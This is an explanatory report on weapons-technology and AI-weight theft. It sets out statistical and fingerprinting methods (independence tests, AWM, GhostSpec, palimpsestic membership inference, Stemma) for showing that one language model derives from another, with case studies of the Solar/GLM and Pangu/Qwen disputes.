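Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company, sold the machine tools, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state arms manufacturer, supplied the computer controls. The largest machines could move along nine independent axes. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) reports that both companies misdescribed the goods to their governments, because Western export rules prohibited selling the Soviet bloc machine tools with three or more such axes.

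| When | Machine tools | Soviet submarines |
|---|---|---|
| About 1975 | | Designers begin to concentrate on quietness |
| 1978 | | The first Victor III goes to sea |
| 1980 | Soviet buyers seek propeller-cutting equipment | |
| April 1981 | Deal for four nine-axis machines | |
| 1981 | | US Navy grasps how quiet the Victor III is |
| April 1983 | Deal for four five-axis machines | |
| By December 1983 | Two nine-axis machines in place in Leningrad | |
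| Late 1984 | All the five-axis machines working | The first Akula enters service |

The Los Angeles Times (1985) gives the date of about 1975, and The Christian Science Monitor gives the date of the first Soviet approach. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (1987) dates the Leningrad installation to 1984, slightly later than King's College London does.

The Toshiba machines can't explain the quietness of the Victor III, an attack submarine that went to sea five years before they arrived. American officials sometimes overlooked this. In the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*, one said that the submarines "started to get silent only after the Toshiba stuff went in". The US Navy didn't realize how quiet the Victor III was until 1981, so even the actual date in these calculations can be wrong by several years.

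The case is stronger for the Akula, an attack submarine that was later and quieter than the Victor III, because the Toshiba machines could have reduced a particular kind of noise. A propeller's blades produce regular low tones as they turn through the uneven water behind the hull. Blades that curve backwards weaken these tones, and the machines could cut such blades. In 1984 the head of the US Navy testified that the Navy was targeting the Victor III's propeller tones. Cote infers that Soviet engineers had already reduced the noise from other machinery, probably by mounting it on platforms that kept vibration from the hull.

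The timing is tight, but a propeller cut in early 1984 could have been ready for the first Akula, though the submarine's designers must have settled most of its design years earlier. A 1989 editor's note from the Naval Submarine League, an American association of submarine supporters, points out that the propeller is only one of many things that have to be quiet. The machines may have removed one of the last obstacles to a quiet submarine, and the Gillis expect outside help to be most valuable when the recipient has already overcome most of the others. The buyers also had computer specialists set up the controls in Leningrad and received a five-year service agreement.

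There are several other explanations for the quieter submarines:

- **Other machine tools.** Toshiba said that its employees had seen French propeller-milling machines in the Soviet Union in 1983. The French manufacturer's director said that any irregular sale would have involved equipment delivered in the 1970s, early enough for the Victor III. Toshiba was trying to avoid American sanctions when it said this, but it was not the only source for such sales. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*, Norwegian police found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold 140 milling machines over ten years.
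- **The Walker ring.** The National Interest's *Russia's Victor III* says that some naval circles supposedly called the class the "Walker submarines". His secrets gave Soviet leaders a strong reason to pay for quieter submarines, and the dates fit. A reason to build them isn't a method for doing so, however.
- **Soviet engineering.** The Naval Submarine League also published an article saying that the Soviets were quieting older submarines with techniques "evidently unlike" American ones. That suggests independent work on at least some of the problem.

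These explanations are compatible. Moscow could have made quietness a priority because of Walker's information, Soviet engineers could have dealt with most of the machinery noise, and the Toshiba machines could then have improved the propellers. Recordings of the same submarine before and after it received a new propeller would help separate the causes if the shipyard had changed little else, but such recordings are secret.

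A forecast made without knowledge of the sale can be used to estimate when the Soviets would have built quiet submarines without it. In 1989 the director of US naval intelligence said that the Akula had reached noise levels not expected until the early 1990s. If that means 1990 to 1993, and the Soviets reached those levels between 1984 and 1986, they were four to nine years early. But this estimate depends on the American forecast, and the forecasters had a poor record. They had been predicting quiet Soviet submarines for some 20 years, and one official testified that they "lost a lot of credibility" when the Delta missile submarine of 1976 proved noisy. After so many early predictions, the forecasters may have started to predict too late.

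Even if the forecast was right, the four to nine years include the effects of Walker's information, Soviet engineering and any other imported tools. The share due to Toshiba also depends on what the buyers would have done if the company had refused. If a French or Italian company could have supplied a suitable machine a year later, Toshiba's sale saved about a year at most. The machines probably helped with the Akula's propellers, but the evidence doesn't support a specific estimate of the years saved.

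Estimates of the financial damage were no more precise. King's College London gives a range of $1 billion to $100 billion for a sale that earned Toshiba about $17 million. The U.S. Naval Institute reported an American estimate that a new generation of anti-submarine systems would cost about $30 billion. Attributing that whole cost to the machines would assume that Soviet submarines would have stayed noisy without them, but the Soviets had already built a quieter submarine, the Victor III.

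### Running stolen AI weights

A thief who steals a blueprint still has to build the aircraft. Stolen AI weights are much closer to a finished product, because they already incorporate what the developers learned by trial and error during training. The thief can use the model without understanding how the developers made it, so he doesn't face the problem the Americans had with Fogbank.

A stolen model can run on modest hardware if it has few users. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Eight specialised chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each hold about 1.5 terabytes, so one server could run it. Engineers might need some weeks to get an unusual architecture working without the developer's own software, and serving millions of customers would require a large data centre. Still, a thief can buy or rent the computers and doesn't have to create an industry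 to make them, as it might with engines.

Improving on the model is much harder. The weights don't include the training data, the order in which the developer used it, or a record of the experiments that failed. The thief can fine-tune the stolen model, or use it to write code and produce training examples, which may speed up work on a successor. But he can't work out the original training method from the weights. He would need the know-how behind the model, and the Gillis' argument applies much better to know-how than to weights.

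Analysts therefore need to estimate the time saved separately for each generation of model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thief has a stolen model running one month after the theft and would otherwise have trained an equally good one 7 to 19 months after it. The theft saved 6 to 18 months on that model, but it may have saved almost nothing on the next one, which the thief still has to train. The 12-month range is still twice the smallest estimate, even though the uncertainty is now in months instead of years.

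Signs of use could also appear much sooner with stolen AI models than with stolen aircraft designs. The F-35 test plan in Su Bin's emails came too late to affect the J-31's shape, but timing alone can't rule out that a rival's AI model released a month after a theft is the stolen one. Stolen training methods would take longer to show, because the thief has to finish a training run first.

A year without a recognisable product is therefore stronger evidence against theft in an AI case than in an aircraft case. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that, within a year, a thief would release a product that investigators would recognise as based on the stolen weights. A year without one has a likelihood ratio of 0.70 ÷ 1, or 0.7, which would lower a 50 per cent suspicion of theft to about 41 per cent. After a theft of fighter designs, nobody expects a new fighter within a year, so a year without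 one would have a ratio of about 1. But a thief who runs the model only on his own computers, to write malicious software or sort intercepted messages, may never release a product. He also has less reason to release the stolen model once better ones are available, so the chance of a visible sign may fall with time instead of rising.

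## Comparing weights when the rival's model can be inspected

If a rival releases an open-weight model, a developer that suspects theft can compare the rival's weights with its own, number by number. The comparison can establish derivation, meaning that one model was trained from the other's weights. It can't show how the rival got the weights, and a careless comparison can make unrelated models look like copies.

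### Why copied weights stay recognisable

Before training, developers set a model's weights to random numbers. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, which are processing nodes between the layer's input and output, and chance largely determines which unit ends up with which function. If a developer trained the same design twice on the same data, starting from different random numbers, the two models might answer questions almost identically, but unit 17 in one would have no particular connection with unit 17 in the other.

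A common measure of resemblance is cosine similarity. For two lists of n numbers, a and b:

Cosine similarity = Σaᵢbᵢ ÷ √(Σaᵢ² × Σbᵢ²)

The cosine similarity of two lists of weights is 1 if one list is a scaled-up version of the other. It is close to 0 if the lists are unrelated and their values scatter evenly around zero. For unrelated lists of n such weights, chance typically moves it away from zero by about 1/√n, or 0.001 for a million weights.

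Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned copy still closely resembles the original. A thief could keep training until the resemblance faded, but that would use up much of the money the theft was meant to save. A close match in weights is therefore excellent evidence of copying.

A thief can hide the match from a naive comparison by reordering the hidden units. If a layer has three units with incoming weights 3, −1 and −2, moving the units along with their outgoing connections can change the list to −2, 3 and −1 without changing what the model does. The cosine similarity between the two lists is −0.5, although one layer is an exact copy of the other. With thousands of units it would be close to 0, as it would be for an unrelated model.

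### A test that gives a p-value

The same symmetry can serve the investigator. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, test the hypothesis that two models started from independent random weights. In its simplest form the test has three steps:

1. Measure the similarity between models A and B.
2. Shuffle A's hidden units at random, which doesn't affect what A does, and measure again. Repeat this many times.
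3. See where the original score ranks among the shuffled ones.

If the models are independent, the score for A's original order is equally likely to have any rank among the shuffled scores. If one model derives from the other, the original order should score highest. With 99 shuffles and the original in first place, the p-value is 1 in 100, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the models are independent. The probability that the models are independent is a different quantity, because it also depends on the other evidence.

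Getting very small p-values this way would take an enormous number of shuffles, so Zhu and colleagues also use a shortcut. They pair each unit in A with a similar unit in B, choosing the one-to-one pairing with the greatest total similarity, and check whether the pairs follow the original order. If dᵢ is the difference between a unit's position and its partner's, and h is the number of units, then:

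r = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² ÷ (h(h² − 1))

The correlation r is 1 when every unit pairs with its own counterpart and near 0 when the pairing is random. For a layer with h units, the standard formula t = r√((h − 2) ÷ (1 − r²)) converts r into a t statistic, which gives a p-value. In a layer with 11,000 units, even an r of 0.05 has a p-value below one in ten million. Fisher's method then combines the layers' p-values by comparing −2Σ ln p with a chi-squared distribution that has two degrees of freedom per layer.

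Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models with the architecture of Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and all 69 gave p-values too small for the computer to store. Independent pairs gave unremarkable p-values, such as 0.16 and 0.60. The related models included Llemma, a mathematics model made by training Llama 2 on 750 billion more tokens, over a third of the amount Meta had used to train Llama 2.

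A victim can use this test without trusting anything the rival says. The p-value is valid no matter how the rival trained its model, as long as the victim's own training treated all hidden units alike, as standard methods do. But a thief who reorders the units after fine-tuning will get an ordinary p-value, so a high p-value doesn't clear the rival.

Zhu and colleagues designed a second version to deal with reordering in models where each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, called the gate and up weights. Anyone who moves a unit has to move both sets together. The investigator pairs the two models' units once using the signals from the gate weights and again using the signals from the up weights, then checks whether the two pairings agree. If the rival's model is a copy, they will agree even if the thief reordered the units.

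This version has no mathematical guarantee, but its output behaved like a p-value on the 141 independent pairs and was close to zero on every related pair. To imitate a thief, Zhu and colleagues took a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 and replaced its 32 blocks of hidden units with newly trained ones, one block at a time. The test still detected the link, though this disguise is fairly mild because it leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

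### The AWM fingerprint

A fingerprint is a property that identifies a model and its derivatives. In *AWM*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked out how a thief could alter a model's weights while keeping its output much the same, then built a fingerprint that survives those alterations. It uses the model's word embeddings and its query and key matrices. The embeddings are a table with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The query and key matrices help determine how strongly each word in a text affects the processing of the others.

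A thief can reorder the columns of the embedding table, reverse some of their signs or multiply the whole table by a constant, provided he makes matching changes elsewhere. He can also rotate the query and key matrices together. AWM allows for all of this:

1. Keep only the tokens that both models have in their vocabularies.
2. Compare every column of one embedding table with every column of the other, and find the one-to-one matching with the highest total cosine similarity, ignoring signs. This recovers the reordering. The sign of each match shows which columns the thief reversed.
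3. Apply the same reordering and signs to the first model's query and key matrices.
4. Compare the matrices layer by layer with a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA).
5. Average the results. With L layers, and s_Q and s_K as the CKA values for the query and key matrices, the score is Σ(|s_Q| + |s_K|) ÷ 2L.

CKA ignores rotation because it compares relationships within each matrix. For a matrix X, the product K = XXᵀ records how similar each row is to every other row. The same product for a second matrix Y is M = YYᵀ. After centring both tables, the usual form of the measure is their cosine similarity:

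CKA = ⟨K, M⟩ ÷ √(⟨K, K⟩ × ⟨M, M⟩)

The angle brackets mean multiplying corresponding entries and adding the results. If a thief multiplies X by a rotation U, the table becomes XUUᵀXᵀ, which equals XXᵀ because UUᵀ is the identity matrix. AWM uses a version of CKA that corrects for a bias in small samples.

Zeng and colleagues tested AWM on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs of models. The related pairs covered six ways of modifying a model, with ten pairs for each: ordinary fine-tuning, long additional training, reinforcement learning, adding images or sound, cutting parts out, and expanding a model into several specialised sub-networks. Every related pair scored higher than every unrelated one. The highest score for an unrelated pair was 1.5 per cent, while most fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 scored above 99 per cent.

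The gap was sometimes narrower. One related model was a version of Llama 3 with about a billion weights, which Meta had cut down from one with eight billion. Its score was 12 standard deviations above the average for unrelated pairs, compared with about 355 for the closest copies. That works out to a score of roughly 4 per cent, so a threshold of 5 per cent would have missed it, even though that threshold would have seemed cautious.

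### GhostSpec

GhostSpec, which Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Transformer*, describe, doesn't try to undo a thief's changes. It uses quantities that those changes leave alone. For each layer, it multiplies the query matrix by the key matrix, and the value matrix by the output matrix, which are two other parts of the same mechanism:

M_qk = W_q W_kᵀ and M_vo = W_v W_o

If a thief rotates both the query and key matrices by R, their product becomes W_q R Rᵀ W_kᵀ, and the rotation cancels. GhostSpec then calculates each product's singular values, which are the amounts by which the matrix stretches space in different directions, listed from largest to smallest. Reordering rows or columns doesn't change them. Earlier research found that fine-tuning mostly changes the small singular values, so GhostSpec keeps the large ones.

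After rescaling the values to run from 0 to 1, it takes the mean squared difference between the two models' lists. If the models have different numbers of layers, it looks for the best alignment and charges a penalty for each layer it skips. It then converts the average distance d into a similarity score:

Score = 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(d − τ)))

Here τ is the distance at which the score is one half, and k controls how sharply the score falls around it.

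Wang and colleagues tested GhostSpec on 55 pairs and reported an F1 score of 0.987. F1 combines missed copies and false alarms into one number, where 1 is perfect. A score of 0.987 on 55 pairs implies a single error. But they chose the threshold that gave the best result on those same pairs, so the error rate on new models is probably higher. GhostSpec also discards a lot of information, since two unrelated models could have similar singular values while stretching space in completely different directions.

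### Control pairs

A similarity score means little until an investigator has also scored control pairs, which are pairs of models already known to be related or unrelated. Zeng and colleagues ran an older method called REEF, which compares the internal signals that models produce from the same text, on Llama 2 and OpenLLaMA, an independent reproduction of the first Llama. The larger versions scored 96 per cent. Without a control pair, an accuser could easily mistake a score that high for proof of copying.

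The best unrelated controls are as alike as possible in everything except their starting weights. Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the architecture of OLMo, an open research model, on the same data but from different random numbers. None of their tests gave a very small p-value, which would have falsely linked the two models. The lowest was 0.027, from the version that allows for reordering, and four independent tests would produce a value that low about 10 per cent of the time. An investigator should demand a much smaller p-value before accusing anyone. The two models were trained on only 18 billion tokens, compared with about 2 trillion for Llama 2.

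Cisco tested its free tool, Model Provenance Kit, on 111 pairs of models, including independent reproductions and unrelated models that split text into the same tokens. The tool made four errors, all on pairs in which someone had drastically shrunk a model or rebuilt its vocabulary. But its initial screening can classify two models as related because their architectures are identical. An accuser should skip that step, since independent models can have identical architectures, as Zhu and colleagues' two OLMo models did.

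| Test | Pairs | Errors | Known or likely weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, exact p-value | 210 | 0 | Reordered hidden units |
| Zhu and colleagues, two pairings | 210 | 0 | No guaranteed false-alarm rate |
| AWM | 150 | 0 | A completely new vocabulary |
| GhostSpec | 55 | 1 | Unrelated models with similar singular values |
| Cisco | 111 | 4 | Drastic shrinking, rebuilt vocabulary |

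From the counts alone, a perfect result on AWM's 150 pairs supports a likelihood ratio of only about 29. With no false alarms in 90 unrelated pairs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. With no misses in 60 related pairs, the true detection rate could be as low as 95 per cent. Even the ratio of 29 is generous, because the 90 pairs come from only 20 models and are not independent. A score of 99 per cent deserves more weight than one just above the threshold, but the counts don't show how much more. The exact p-value is more informative here, because its false-alarm rate is derived mathematically rather than estimated from a count of control pairs.

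These test sets also don't show how well the methods would work against a deliberate thief. Most of the related models come from developers who openly named the original and had no reason to disguise it. A thief may accept a slightly worse model to hide where it came from. The code for AWM and GhostSpec is public, so he can run both on his model and keep altering it until the scores fall, before investigators see it. He could also distil the stolen model into a new one that starts from random weights, which would leave no match in the weights.

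Wang and colleagues tried one deliberate attack. They fine-tuned a small Llama model to do its tasks well while moving its singular values as far as possible from the original's, and found it hard to move them much without making the model worse. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one small model and one kind of attack.

A strong match is therefore much better evidence of copying than a weak match is of innocence. If half of all determined thieves could escape detection, a low score would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.5 and would reduce a 20 per cent probability of theft to about 11 per cent.

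### Solar and GLM

On 1 January 2026 Ko Suk-hyun, head of the South Korean start-up Sionic AI, accused another start-up, Upstage, of deriving its Solar Open 100B model from GLM-4.5-Air. Zhipu AI, a Chinese company, had published GLM's weights, so nobody alleged a break-in. But Upstage was one of five teams in a government programme to develop South Korean models from scratch, and the government was about to eliminate one team. According to KoreaTechDesk, the science ministry expected evidence that each team had started from random weights and could trace its whole training process.

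Ko compared the models' layer-normalisation weights, which help keep a network's values within a stable range. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that he found the weights 96.8 per cent similar in some sections. A later reanalysis from Ko's side, published on GitHub as *solar vs glm*, gives the cosine similarity behind the accusation as 0.99.

Cosine similarity is a bad measure for these weights, because most of them are positive and have similar values. Two lists like that point in nearly the same direction even if their ups and downs have nothing in common. If both lists have mean m and standard deviation s, and their patterns are unrelated, then:

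Cosine similarity ≈ m² ÷ (m² + s²)

Unrelated lists score about 0.96 when the standard deviation is a fifth of the mean, and 0.99 when it is a tenth. Ko's figures are therefore what one might expect from two unrelated models.

The remedy is to subtract each list's mean before comparing them, which gives the Pearson correlation:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) ÷ √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²)

In the reanalysis, the correlation between Solar and GLM fell to about 0.01. Two control models were also compared with GLM. INTELLECT-3, which another company had fine-tuned from GLM, had a correlation of about 1.0, while Phi, an unrelated Microsoft model, had one of about 0.02, similar to Solar's. Ko could have run the same controls before he made the accusation.

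A correlation of 0.01 rules out ordinary fine-tuning fairly convincingly, but can't rule out a disguised copy. If a thief reordered the values that pass between GLM's layers, the layer-normalisation weights would be reordered too. Their correlation with the originals would drop to about zero, while the raw cosine similarity stayed high. According to the reanalysis, these weights are not enough to decide whether one model derives from another.

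Upstage's training records were better evidence on that point. Its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, presented them in Seoul on 2 January to about 70 people from industry and government, and Digital Today reports that about 2,000 more watched online at one time. He showed training logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages. KoreaTechDesk describes curves in which the model's prediction error started high and gradually fell, while its score on MMLU, a standard test, rose. A model fine-tuned from GLM would normally have started with a low error.

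A set of checkpoints is much harder to fake than a log, because each checkpoint has to lead to the next and the last has to lead to the released model. An outside examiner can compare the checkpoints with one another and with GLM, or resume training from one and see whether the result resembles the next. A one-day presentation doesn't amount to such an examination. The government programme said it would do further verification of its own.

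Some of Kim's other arguments were weaker. He pointed out that the disputed weights made up about 0.0004 per cent of the model, or roughly 400,000 numbers, and said this showed that the other 99.9996 per cent was completely different. But the size of the part that Ko compared is no evidence about the rest. Layer-normalisation weights can also be a good place to look for copying, despite being so few, because they change little during fine-tuning. Cisco's tool uses them as one of its five signals from the weights.

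Kim also said that only about 80,000 of the 196,000 tokens in Solar's vocabulary, or 41 per cent, were in GLM's, whereas related vocabularies usually share more than 70 per cent. This is modest evidence that Upstage did not copy GLM, because a company can give a copied model a new vocabulary. A shared vocabulary would have been equally modest evidence of copying, because many unrelated models use the same one. Cisco leaves vocabulary out of its verdicts for that reason.

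Ko apologised to Kim and others on 3 January for the suddenness of the allegation. He said he had gone public before checking further because the model was a matter of national importance. *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions* (Yoo, 2026) also describes the dispute as ending with an apology and technical verification.

### Pangu and Qwen

A 2025 dispute over a Huawei model ended less clearly. That July, a group calling itself HonestAGI published a paper claiming that Huawei had derived Pangu Pro MoE from Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The group measured how widely the weights varied in each layer's attention matrices, including the query and key matrices, and compared how this spread changed from layer to layer in the two models. It reported a correlation of 0.927.

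Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim. It said it had not built Pangu by continuing to train another company's model, and that it had designed the architecture itself for Huawei's Ascend chips. It acknowledged using some open-source code and said it had followed the licences. Critics of the paper said the same calculation also gave high correlations for models with no known connection.

The criticism is plausible, because the method reduces the millions of weights in each of a layer's matrices to a single number. If the spread of the weights tends to rise or fall with depth in many models, their curves will correlate whether or not anyone copied. Treating that correlation as evidence of copying is much the same mistake as comparing Solar and GLM without removing the mean. Only control pairs can show how common the trend is.

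Wang and colleagues later applied GhostSpec to Pangu and seven other models. Pangu scored 0.93 with Qwen2.5-14B and 0.95 with OpenMath-Nemotron-14B, a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-14B. For comparison, those two scored 0.96 with each other. Pangu's scores with Llama 2 and an earlier Qwen model were close to zero.

However, Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's earlier Qwen model scored 0.78 with each other, the highest score among the 18 pairs with no known relationship. None of these pairs reached 0.93, but with so few pairs, the true rate of false alarms at that level could be as high as 15 per cent. The result therefore supports a likelihood ratio of only about 6 in favour of derivation. Wang and colleagues likewise describe a potential connection that needs further evidence.

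Huawei has published Pangu's weights, so investigators don't have to rely on summaries of each layer. AWM and the test that pairs hidden units twice both use much more detail, so they would be better ways to determine whether Huawei started from Qwen. If it did, its account of how it made Pangu was false, but it didn't steal secret weights, because Alibaba had released Qwen2.5-14B for others to use.

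Even a certain match with unpublished weights does not prove a break-in. Zhu and colleagues confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Llama 2. Mistral's chief executive had already said this and that an employee of one of its customers had leaked the model. A rival that built on Miqu could have downloaded it from a public website.

### Which model came first?

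AWM and GhostSpec give the same score whether an investigator compares A with B or B with A, so they can show that two models are related but not which developer copied the other. An accused company could accept the match and claim that the accuser had copied its model. Neither company might have copied the other if both started from the same public model.

In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) try to recover the direction by adding a third related model, which they call a witness. Each model can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for every weight. A developer fine-tunes a parent model twice, on different material, and produces two children. Because the space has billions of dimensions, the directions from the parent to the two children will usually be almost at right angles, so their cosine similarity is near 0.

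From one of the children, the parent and the other child lie in partly the same direction, because the route to either begins by undoing the first child's own fine-tuning. Let ρ be the cosine similarity between the two changes, and λ the size of the first child's change divided by the size of the second's. The cosine similarity is then:

From the parent: ρ

From the first child: (λ − ρ) ÷ √(λ² + 1 − 2λρ)

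If the changes are equally large and at right angles, the two figures are 0 and about 0.71. The investigator calculates the figure from each of the two disputed models and takes the model with the lower figure as the parent. The rule works as long as ρ is less than half of λ. It can fail if the child's change is much smaller than the witness's, or if both developers trained on similar material.

Li and colleagues tested the method on 176 language models in 16 families. With a single witness, it identified the parent 95.3 per cent of the time. Averaging over all available witnesses raised this to 99.4 per cent. An older rule, which treats the model with the smaller weights overall as the parent, was right 76.9 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues took the correct answers from developers' declarations on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. They did not test models that someone had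 tampered with to mislead investigators.

In a theft case, a witness that the victim made by fine-tuning its own model would bias the result in the victim's favour. If the victim had in fact copied the rival, the three models would form a chain, from the rival's model to the victim's to the witness. The other two models would lie in unrelated directions from the victim's model, because the victim's changes and the witness's changes were separate, but in partly the same direction from the rival's model. The rule would therefore wrongly name the victim's model as the parent.

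The method identifies the model in the middle, which is the parent if the witness branched off from it separately. In the families that Li and colleagues collected, most models came directly from a common base, so the model in the middle was usually the parent. In a dispute between two companies, a witness that only one of them could have made doesn't meet that condition. A third party's model is safer, but someone still has to establish where it came from.

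It is harder to tell whether one model was derived from the other or both were derived from the same parent. Li and colleagues' method did this with a balanced accuracy of 82.4 per cent, which is the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of pair. It is often simpler to compare both disputed models with public models that might be their common ancestor. Cisco's tool includes fingerprints of about 150 public models for this purpose.

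Training records can show who copied whom when comparing the weights can't. A developer that trained a model from scratch should have dated checkpoints going back to the random starting weights, as Upstage said it had for Solar. A company that started with someone else's finished model can show only its later changes. Release dates are less reliable, because a thief can publish a stolen model before its owner does.

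## Testing a rival model that can only be queried

Companies that sell access to their models often keep the weights on their own servers, so outsiders cannot compare them with the weights of other models. A developer that suspects a rival's model was derived from its own can then only send it prompts and study the output. The developer can still look for signs of derivation by comparing that output with its own model and training records.

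### What the owner can use

A language model generates text one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it picks one. Some services return only the text, while others also return probabilities, usually for the few most likely tokens. The owner can run its own model on the same prompts and see every probability. If the owner kept good records, it also knows the order in which the model received its training data.

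| Test | What the owner needs | What the rival's service must return |
|---|---|---|
| Palimpsestic test | Its training data, in order | Token probabilities, or millions of very short answers |
| Stemma | The original's weights | 160 answers to multiple-choice questions |
| Output signature | The weights of the original's last layer | Probabilities for thousands of tokens after the same prompt |
| Implanted fingerprint | A secret list of prompts and responses, trained in before the theft | Text answers |

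Independently trained models can give the same answer very often, so the obvious test, counting how often two models agree, can wrongly suggest copying. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried a published method of this kind on Pythia, a family of open research models. Two Pythia models with about 1.4 billion weights each, trained separately on largely the same text, had a similarity score of 0.80, while one of them scored only 0.77 with a fine-tuned version of itself. The method gave the independent pair a p-value of about 1 in 100,000, which an accuser could easily have taken as proof of copying.

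The score of 0.80 stood out because the method compared it with those of ten models from other developers, which scored between 0.49 and 0.65. Those ten were poor controls for two models that had learned from nearly the same text.

*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses similar scores to search for a model's ancestors among many candidates. The procedure tests whether any candidate is significantly closer to the suspect than the rest. If so, it moves the closest one to a list of likely ancestors and repeats the test, stopping when the remaining candidates are about equally distant. In a trial with 50 candidates, two of them real ancestors, it found both 96 per cent of the time, and its lists averaged 2.1 models. An owner could use it to check whether a rival had started from a public model. But one of its two measures of closeness is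 how often the models agree on the next token, so an independent model trained on the same text as a real ancestor might be listed too.

### The order of the training data

The palimpsestic membership test avoids this problem by using the order of the owner's training data. A palimpsest is a parchment that someone has reused, with traces of the earlier writing still visible. Language models also retain traces of their training text, and the traces of recent text are stronger. A passage from late in training therefore tends to have a slightly higher probability than a similar passage from early on. The test has five steps:

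1. Take a random sample of passages from the owner's training data, and note when in training the model received each one.
2. Find the probability that the rival's model gives to each passage.
3. Divide it by the probability from a reference model that is known to be independent. This allows for the fact that some passages are easier to predict than others.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between these ratios and the training order.
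5. Convert the correlation into a p-value. The formula is the one that Zhu and colleagues use for paired hidden units, with the number of passages in place of the number of units.

If the owner shuffled its data at random, an independent model's probabilities can't depend on the order, even if its developer used the same documents, so any correlation is due to chance. The answer-counting method had wrongly linked two Pythia models. When this test compared each model with the other's training order, the p-values were 0.15 and 0.96. When it compared each model with its own order, both p-values were below 10⁻²².

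Kuditipudi and colleagues found correlations of only about 0.001 to 0.1 even when they tested a model on its own training data, so the test needs many passages. A correlation of 0.01 gives a t statistic of about 1 with 10,000 passages, which is hardly any evidence, but about 10 with a million passages, where the p-value is around 10⁻²³. A good reference model can cut the number of passages needed by a factor of ten.

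The test also revealed that the developers of one widely used Pythia model had probably mislabelled it. The model showed no correlation with the training order in its documentation, but it did correlate with the order of a different version of the data (p ≈ 10⁻⁶⁰).

To see whether the signal survives further training, Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 models that various developers had fine-tuned from Pythia or from OLMo, another open family. Counting any p-value below 1 in 10,000 as a match would have caught 38 of the 41, or 93 per cent. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, that gives a likelihood ratio of about 9,000 in favour of derivation. The three models it would have missed were small and had become much worse than their base models at predicting ordinary text. In a separate check, an OLMo model still had a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰ after training on another 544 billion tokens.

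The paper is inconsistent about how many tokens this took. The main text gives 100,000 for each Pythia model, while the appendix gives 100,000 passages of 64 tokens, or 6.4 million in total. The larger figure fits the small correlations better. The appendix figures for OLMo come to at least 64 million tokens per model. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimate that querying a commercial service with 64 million tokens would usually give a p-value below 0.001. Those queries would have cost about $180 at OpenAI's May 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 mini.

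The test is harder but still possible when a service returns only text. The owner can send the start of each passage and record whether the model's next token matches the one in the training data, which gives a very rough estimate of that token's probability. With three million prompts and one answer to each, testing an OLMo model on its own training data gave a p-value of 0.00016. Four answers per prompt lowered it to below one in a million.

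The p-value depends more on assumptions about the owner than about the rival. The owner must have shuffled its data and kept a private record of the order. A rival could produce a correlation without having the weights if it stole the ordered data and trained a new model on it in the same sequence. A chat service that adds its own instructions to each prompt would probably weaken the signal, but it could not create a false one. As with the tests on weights, a high p-value doesn't clear the rival.

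Sometimes the owner can't query the model and has only text that it may have written, such as posts from a suspicious account. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried two ways of testing such text:

- **Matching phrases.** They counted how many short phrases in the text also occurred in each batch of training data, and checked whether later batches had more matches. Even for an unmodified Pythia model, the median p-value was 0.025 with 1.28 million tokens of text, and it took 19.2 million to bring it down to 0.00026.
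- **Repeating the end of training.** They retrained copies of the original from a late checkpoint, with the remaining data in a different order each time, and checked whether the text was more probable under the original than under the copies. With 640 tokens from an OLMo model of 7 billion weights, the median p-value was 0.0014, but a quarter of the trials gave 0.06 or more.

Repeating part of the training needs far less text but much more computing. In tests on very small models, it also became unreliable once the suspect had received extra training on as little as 1 per cent of the original amount of data. Neither method would be much use on a short text from a heavily modified copy.

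### Shared wrong answers

Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, describe a test that needs far fewer queries. It looks at which option a model chooses in multiple-choice questions. All the questions on which a model picks a given option form what they call a decision region, and a fine-tuned model tends to keep the regions of the model it came from. Correct answers are little help in identifying a copy, since most good models share them. Stemma therefore uses the original's mistakes:

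1. Put 3,000 questions from MMLU to the original. Ask each question four times, rotating the four options so that each appears once under every letter.
2. Keep the questions on which the original picks the same wrong option in more than half of the orders and on average prefers it to the alternatives. Drop those on which an unrelated model often makes the same mistake.
3. Rank the rest by how strongly the original prefers its wrong option and how rarely the unrelated model chooses it. Keep the top 40.
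4. Put the 40 questions to the rival's model in all four orders. The score is the share of the 160 answers that match the original's mistakes.

Carefully chosen questions distinguish a derived model from an unrelated one much better than random questions do. With 40 random questions, a fine-tuned version of a Qwen model agreed with the original on 32, and an unrelated Qwen model agreed on 21. With 40 questions that Stemma selected, the fine-tuned version agreed on 39 and the unrelated model on 10, which is the number expected from guessing.

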